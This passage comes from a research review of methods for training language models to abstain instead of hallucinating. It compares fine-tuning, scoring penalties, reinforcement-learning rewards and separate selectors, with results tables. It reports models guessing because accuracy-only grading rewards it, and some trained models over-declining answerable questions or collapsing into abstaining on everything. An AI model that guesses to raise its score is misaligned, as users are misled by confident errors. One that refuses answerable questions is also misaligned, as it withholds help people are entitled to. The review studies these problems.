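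They tested this on six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and compared it with a version that used R-Tuning-style correctness labels. The table gives the share of each model's answers that were wrong, which is different from the hallucination rate used so far.

| Model | Before training | With correctness labels | With the model's own doubt | Coverage in the last case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
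| Llama 3.2 1B | 71% | 40% | 39% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 15% | 16% | 38% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66% | 22% | 19% | 9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58% | 21% | 18% | 19% |

Asaria and colleagues detected no difference between the two methods on any of the six models. They could have missed a small difference because they used 700 test questions and trained each version once.

This result fits poorly with the idea that cleaner data teaches a model its limits. The label-free training set contains every confident mistake the model made, stated as fact, so it would fail a fact-check. Yet the model learned to abstain about as well from it as from a set checked against an answer key. In both sets, "I'm not sure" tended to appear where this particular model was weak.

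The method can't catch false answers that the model gives with high confidence, and it trains the model to repeat them. In the results that Asaria and colleagues discuss as their main limitation, the model still gave confident wrong answers to 36% of all questions.

Coverage was also very low. Assuming the models answered nearly every question before training, the share of all questions they got right fell from about 55% to about 32% for Llama 3.1 8B and from about 34% to about 7% for Qwen3 4B. Much of the improvement in the table comes from answering only the easiest questions. A developer could get a similar effect without training by having the original model answer only when its confidence is above a threshold.

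### Questions about things that don't exist

Another approach uses made-up terms to try to teach models the habit of admitting ignorance, separately from any particular fact. No model should recognise a term that doesn't exist, so the same dataset could be used for every model without relabelling.

In *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026) built such a dataset, HypoTermInstruct. They took invented terms such as "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology", checked that the terms did not appear in three search engines or a large text corpus, and wrote questions that paired each with a real term. Larger models wrote the training answers, which explain the real term and describe the invented one as unknown.

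Their experiment is unusually well controlled. They fine-tuned the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, using 100 training settings for each of these four models. Each setting had two runs on the same number of examples, for 800 runs in total. One run used ordinary instruction data, and in the other the new questions replaced about 13% of that data. The table gives the median change within pairs, in percentage points.

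| Model | Handling invented terms | True share of claims in biographies | MMLU exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | +0.19 | +0.39 | −0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | +1.15 | +0.86 | −0.26 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | +24.95 | +0.69 | −0.35 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | +25.91 | +0.61 | −0.31 |

Gemma learned to flag invented terms as unfamiliar, but Llama hardly did. The accuracy of their biographies of real people rose by less than one point in every case. Gemma's biographies improved no more than Llama's despite its much larger gain on the trained task, as one would expect if recognising a fake term and noticing a gap in one's knowledge of a real person are mostly separate skills.

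Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel are more optimistic. In their example, two models wrote biographies of the singer Liam Payne, and both wrongly called him an actor. The control model then invented an acting career for him, but the model trained on invented terms did not. The researchers took this example from the pair of runs with the largest difference in score, so it doesn't show what usually happens.

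They also found that the direction in the network that separates real from invented terms is almost at right angles to the one that separates easy from hard questions. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles. The finding is therefore as consistent with their view, that a model can learn humility without losing knowledge, as with the possibility that the new habit has little to do with how well the model knows real facts.

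The training did little harm elsewhere. Models said they lacked information about real terms slightly more often, by at most 1.8 points, but they less often ignored the terms altogether, so they gave more useful answers overall. The base models' safety in response to harmful requests did fall by about two points.

### Does learned abstention carry over?

R-Tuning called refusal a "meta-skill" that doesn't depend on the task. Later evidence is mixed, and support for this claim gets weaker as new questions differ more from the training data.

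Yang and colleagues trained their models only on TriviaQA, then tested them on questions that people had typed into Google. The version that made a training example of every attempted answer abstained on 65% of the questions that neither it nor the original model got right, close to its 68% on TriviaQA. But it also declined 24% of the questions the original model had answered correctly, up from 16% on TriviaQA. For the plain threshold version, that second rate stayed at 10%, while abstention on questions that neither model got right fell from 48% to 31%.

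Yang and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, which the model couldn't have seen. The best versions abstained on about 87% of them. Since all these questions concern unseen papers, a model could do well by declining any question that seems to be about a paper. On a separate test of familiar facts, the same versions wrongly declined only 5% to 9% of questions, so they weren't declining everything, but they could still have been declining based on topic.

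Zhu and colleagues' results on Google questions were less encouraging. They score a model as

right − wrong × (original right / original wrong)

which comes to zero if a model abstains at random and otherwise answers as before. Llama 3 8B scored −0.1 after the basic recipe and 0.4 after the improved one, compared with about 19 and 22 on TriviaQA. Simply telling the original model that it could say "I don't know" scored 5.0. Some of the damage came from fine-tuning itself. A control model that trained on true answers throughout fell from 40% right to 21%, so these scores mix lost facts with misplaced abstentions.

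*DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models on questions that they could answer from retrieved documents, from memory or from both. Trust-Align 7B, a model fine-tuned to abstain, declined 90% of the unanswerable questions, up from 57% before that training. But it attempted only 43% of the answerable ones, and its accuracy on those was 57%, slightly below the original model's 61%. If it had been declining the questions it would have got wrong, its accuracy on the rest should have risen. The paper concludes that such training moves a model along the trade-off between answering and abstaining without improving that trade-off.

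*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier studies that similarly concluded that abstention learned through instruction tuning carries over poorly to other subjects and models, and that later fine-tuning can erode it. *Abstain-R1* (2026) provides some contrary evidence from reinforcement learning, reporting that abstention carried over to PopQA and to questions about Carnatic music, the classical music of southern India.

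Obscure facts about real things are the hardest case, and the most important because models make most of their mistakes there. Asaria and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B was wrong on 89% of questions about the least popular quarter of subjects and 32% of those about the most popular. Jung and Gonen compared finished models and found that those which abstain on invented concepts also tend to abstain on rare ones. This doesn't show that training a model on invented concepts will improve it on rare ones, and the HypoTermInstruct biographies suggest that it helps very little.

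In An and colleagues' tests on SimpleQA, the benefit of R-Tuning depended heavily on the model. With prompting alone, Llama 3 8B had an F1 score of 64 for abstaining on questions it would get wrong, and R-Tuning on TriviaQA raised that to 96. The same training raised Qwen3 8B's score only from 59 to 64. Nearly all SimpleQA questions are beyond an 8-billion-parameter model, so a score of 64 means Qwen3 still made up answers to roughly half of them. Removing the doubtful training examples raised Qwen3's score only to 67.

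## Preferences, rewards and grading that make abstaining pay

The remedies so far all change the text or answers that a model imitates. Kalai and colleagues instead attribute persistent guessing to incentives. They argue that pretraining leaves a model with facts it can only guess at, and that the model keeps guessing after later training because guessing is rewarded. Developers choose between models, datasets and training methods partly by benchmark scores, and most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

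### The break-even rule

Suppose a model gets the coke figure, 24.8, right on three tries out of ten. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, answering scores 0.3 on average and abstaining scores 0. Answering would still be better even if the model were right only one time in a thousand. Kalai and colleagues proved that abstaining is never the best choice under right-or-wrong grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

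A penalty for errors changes this. Let a right answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. An answer with probability p of being right then scores, on average,

p − L × (1 − p)

The average score for answering is above zero only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). The table gives this score at four levels of p.

| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Answer only above | p = 30% | p = 60% | p = 80% | p = 95% |
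|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.80 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

AA-Omniscience subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one (L = 1). Kang and colleagues give +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so L = 1.5, and answering and abstaining score equally on average when the model has a 60% chance of being right. A grader can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving one point for a right answer, zero for a wrong one and L / (1 + L) for abstaining. When L is 3, abstaining earns 0.75 points.

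Of ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues took from popular leaderboards, only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even WildBench may score such an admission below an answer with hallucinations, because it gives 3 or 4 out of 10 to a reply that doesn't help solve the problem and 5 or 6 to a fair reply containing hallucinations.

Results from two OpenAI models on SimpleQA show how scoring by accuracy can reward guessing over abstaining. o4-mini got 20.6% of questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest, so an accuracy leaderboard would rank it lower. When the prompt said that abstaining would earn nothing, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini. Only about one in ten of its extra answers was right, compared with 43% of the answers it had given by default, so its abstentions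 had mostly been well placed.

### Telling the model how it will be graded

Kalai and colleagues tested whether a different scoring rule would favor a simple way of reducing hallucinations. A model answers each question twice, independently, then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. The researchers tried this with four leading models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first without mentioning any scoring rule. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the reported scores.

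| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who wanted to top an accuracy leaderboard would leave it out.

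The researchers then added the scoring rule to each prompt, with penalties equivalent to L = 0, 1, 3 and 9. The check now raised every model's score at every penalty. At L = 1, for example, GPT-5's right-minus-wrong score rose from 18 to 30. The result at L = 0 is less relevant to abstention, because the researchers used a different check there that picked the better of the two answers and never abstained.

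Much of the benefit comes from the penalty itself. The check already scores better in all four cases when L = 1 is applied to the original answers, which the models gave without being told the rule. Stating the rule also makes the models more cautious. Without the check, Grok 4's right-minus-wrong score rose from 2 to 22 when the prompt included the rule.

The models weren't cautious enough, though. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. A negative score at L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers the model gave were right, even though the prompt gave 75% credit for abstaining. A model needs a good estimate of p to follow the break-even rule, and these models overestimated it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how much an error would harm them.

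### What happens when only right answers earn a reward

Reinforcement learning updates a model's weights according to a scoring rule. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four Qwen and Llama models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, giving 1 point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, such as maths problems missing a necessary number. Training lowered abstention on these questions by more than 80% in some cases. Afterwards, the three larger models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each abstained on at most 9% of the questions in each of three unanswerable sets.

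As a remedy, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with versions that another model had made unsolvable, and rewarded "I don't know" as the correct answer to those. For the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, abstention rose from 8% to 85% on unanswerable maths problems and from 9% to 99% on unanswerable factual questions. Accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on school maths and from 57% to 50% on a set of 40 competition problems. It stayed at 72% on a third test.

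This remedy changes the data as much as the incentive, and it teaches the model to spot faulty questions rather than recognise its own limits. If a problem has a solution that the model can't find, "I don't know" still earns no reward, so guessing is still the better choice. The 99% figure is also hard to interpret because all five answerable test sets were maths, so a model that had learned to decline most factual questions would get the same score.

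### Paying for abstention

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Its training algorithm samples several replies to a question and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely.

Suppose a model replies to the coke question eight times, with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. If a right answer scores +1 and everything else scores −1, the average is −0.75. Abstentions score below that average, so training makes them less likely, as it does wrong answers. TruthRL scores abstentions 0 instead, which raises the average to −0.5. Abstentions are now above the average, so training makes them more likely. If the eight replies were four right answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions, TruthRL's average would be +0.25 and training would discourage abstaining. The change comes when right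 and wrong answers are equally common, which is the 50% break-even point for L = 1.

These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, answering from memory, on CRAG, the set of factual questions that supplied the training data:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompting only | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| SFT on the true answers | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% |
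| Reward for right answers only | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

TruthRL removed nearly two thirds of the model's wrong answers and lowered its accuracy by less than 2 points. Training the model to imitate true answers increased wrong answers and reduced accuracy. Rewarding only right answers gave the highest accuracy, but the model stopped abstaining.

TruthRL's training to abstain carried over to other questions better than R-Tuning's did. On questions typed into Google, wrong answers fell from 49% to 31%, while right answers stayed at 44%. On a school maths test, the TruthRL model abstained on 3% of problems and got 85% right, while the R-Tuning model abstained on 91%. But on MuSiQue, where each question requires several linked facts, the TruthRL model gave about twice as many wrong answers as right ones.

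Reinforcement learning may have an advantage because it scores the model's current replies. Wei and colleagues also tried marking the questions that the original model got wrong in all 256 attempts, and giving +1 for abstaining on those. With retrieved documents in the prompt, this lowered the right-minus-wrong score on CRAG from 37 to 33. They think the marks went out of date as the model improved, which is the problem Zhu and colleagues found in fine-tuning labels.

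In principle, a developer could set the model's caution through the reward for abstaining. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 correspond to break-even points of 25%, 50% and 75%. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, again with documents, these rewards produced abstention rates of 15%, 24% and 34%. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison without documents, on three models and three sets of questions. There, however, coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of the nine cases, and a lower reward for abstaining didn't always make the model answer more.

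Training can also collapse. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, gave partial credit for abstaining on maths problems and found that a small Qwen model could end up abstaining on everything. Once nearly all its replies are abstentions, it hardly ever produces a right answer for training to reinforce. They replaced the average reward with

(1 − c) × log(probability of a right answer) + c × log(probability of not being wrong)

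where c sets the level of caution. The first term falls steeply as right answers become rare, so training keeps pushing the model to solve problems.

They trained one model at five values of c, each with its own wording in the prompt, from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". On problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, the most cautious prompt cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%. Right answers also fell by 3.1 points, a loss of at least a seventh, since the model had been solving at most 21% of the problems. More cautious prompts also made the model abstain more often on unanswerable questions in other fields, including history and medicine.

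### Rewarding honest confidence

A reward can also target confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q, between 0 and 1, along with each answer. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), gives

- 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer
- −q² for a wrong one

A model with a 30% chance of being right earns −0.4 on average if it claims 100% confidence and 0.09 if it claims 30%. In general, the model does best by stating its true probability p of being right, which earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

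Some ways of scoring confidence lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, the honest 30% answer would earn about −0.31. The model could do better by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on HotpotQA questions, which combine facts from two Wikipedia passages, and sometimes withheld one or both passages.

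| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

With the ordinary reward, calibration error on HotpotQA fell only because accuracy rose. An accuracy of 63% and a calibration error of 0.37 are what you would expect from a model that always claims almost 100% confidence, and the AUROC of 0.50 is no better than chance. RLCR fixed most of this while lowering accuracy by less than a point. A second model trained to grade the first one's answers did nearly as well, but this approach requires running two large models. RLCR doesn't teach the model to abstain, so someone still has to choose a confidence level below which to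 withhold the answer.

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of reward. The penalty for a wrong answer is larger if the model gave the answer's words a high probability, and the reward for abstaining depends on how the model's other replies to the same question turned out. In the coke example, abstaining would earn about +0.44 with one right answer and five wrong ones, and about −0.27 with four right and two wrong.

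In tests on three sets of questions, all with retrieved documents, CalibraRL lowered calibration error by 31% on average compared with the untrained models. Its advantage over TruthRL depended on the model. With Qwen 2.5 7B, CalibraRL got about 40% of questions right and 19% wrong, compared with 38% and 23% for TruthRL. With Llama 3 8B, CalibraRL abstained more often than TruthRL but was no better at choosing when to abstain, since right and wrong answers both fell by about 6 points and the gap between them stayed at 22 points.

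### Leaving the decision to a separate selector

Developers can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate selector to decide which answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues compared the two approaches with Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). Their scoring rule had break-even points of 65% and 85%. To build the selector, they fine-tuned a small add-on to the model on 8,000 graded answers to predict whether an answer was right. The table shows results on 2,000 TriviaQA questions, averaged over both break-even points.

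| System | Coverage | Wrong, as a share of answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that states the break-even point | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Reinforcement learning, four versions | 28–46% | 22–31% | −0.027 to +0.009 |
| Filter based on the model's own P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 |

The selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors. Most of the additional answers came at the 85% break-even point, where the filter had shown only two answers out of 2,000. At 65%, both systems answered about 40% of questions, and the share of wrong answers was 16% for the selector and 23% for the filter.

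The four versions of reinforcement learning differed in how they grouped replies and varied the penalty. None of these changes gave a consistent gain across three training runs per version. The penalty may still have had an effect, since all four versions scored well above the prompt alone. In an earlier experiment by the same team, rewards that penalised errors also did much better than right-or-wrong rewards. But no version beat the filter, which needed only 500 graded answers to set its scale and no new training of the model.

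Terven and colleagues give one reason such training can fail. If all eight replies to a question are answers, raising the penalty lowers every reward by the same amount and doesn't change how the replies compare. The model can learn from the penalty only if it already abstains sometimes. They trained on only 504 questions and caution that their result doesn't refute TruthRL. The selector scored slightly worse than always abstaining on questions people had typed into Google.

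*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* supports the case for a separate selector with a larger comparison. It tests methods at the same coverage, so a model can't score better just by answering fewer questions. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the original model would have got 84.3% wrong on average. The figure was 84.6% for a filter that checked whether the original model's repeated answers agreed in meaning, so the filter chose when to abstain just as well. TruthRL's error rate was lower because it answered more questions correctly, not because it was better at choosing when to abstain.

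The researchers then trained models for accuracy alone and added a probe that read their activations to decide which answers to withhold. At equal coverage, the error rate among the answers given was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's on average, and lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. This fits the evidence that models already contain a usable signal of their errors. The model itself still guesses, though, and anyone who runs it without the probe will see those guesses.

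### Abstention after each stage of training OLMo 3

In practice, developers combine imitation, preferences and rewards. The developers of OLMo 3 published the 7-billion-parameter model after each step, which gives a rare view of the process. *Stick to What You Know* tested these versions on the same 500 biographies and 500 WildHalu subjects as its own models. The number of false claims is again calculated from the number and share of true ones.

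| Latest stage | Abstentions on biographies | True claims | False claims | Share true | Abstentions on WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9 | 4,638 | about 10,500 | 30.7% | 7 |
| Preference training | 200 | 5,230 | about 6,200 | 45.7% | 25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | about 4,500 | 51.8% | 29 |

Nearly all the abstention appeared during preference training. After that stage, the model wrote 191 fewer biographies but made more true claims in total, because the biographies it did write were longer. Each still contained about 21 false claims, so total errors fell because the model wrote fewer biographies. Reinforcement learning added only 29 abstentions but cut the false claims to about 17 per biography. It didn't reduce abstention here, although it had in Shi and colleagues' maths experiments. On WildHalu, where the model knew more, the share of true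 claims stayed between 77% and 79% throughout.

Models can learn to abstain without preference training. Recall Rewrite produced 120 abstentions on biographies with supervised fine-tuning alone, compared with three from the same base model trained on the original human answers.

The stages also differ in more than their method, since each starts from the previous version and uses its own prompts and replies. No version skips a stage or applies a different method to the same examples. The jump from 9 to 200 could therefore come from comparing good replies with bad ones, from the particular replies compared, or from the way preference training built on the earlier fine-tuning. Preference data can itself mark a model's limits, as phi-4's did. Separating the effect of the incentive from that of the data would require training on the same marked examples with and without the comparison.
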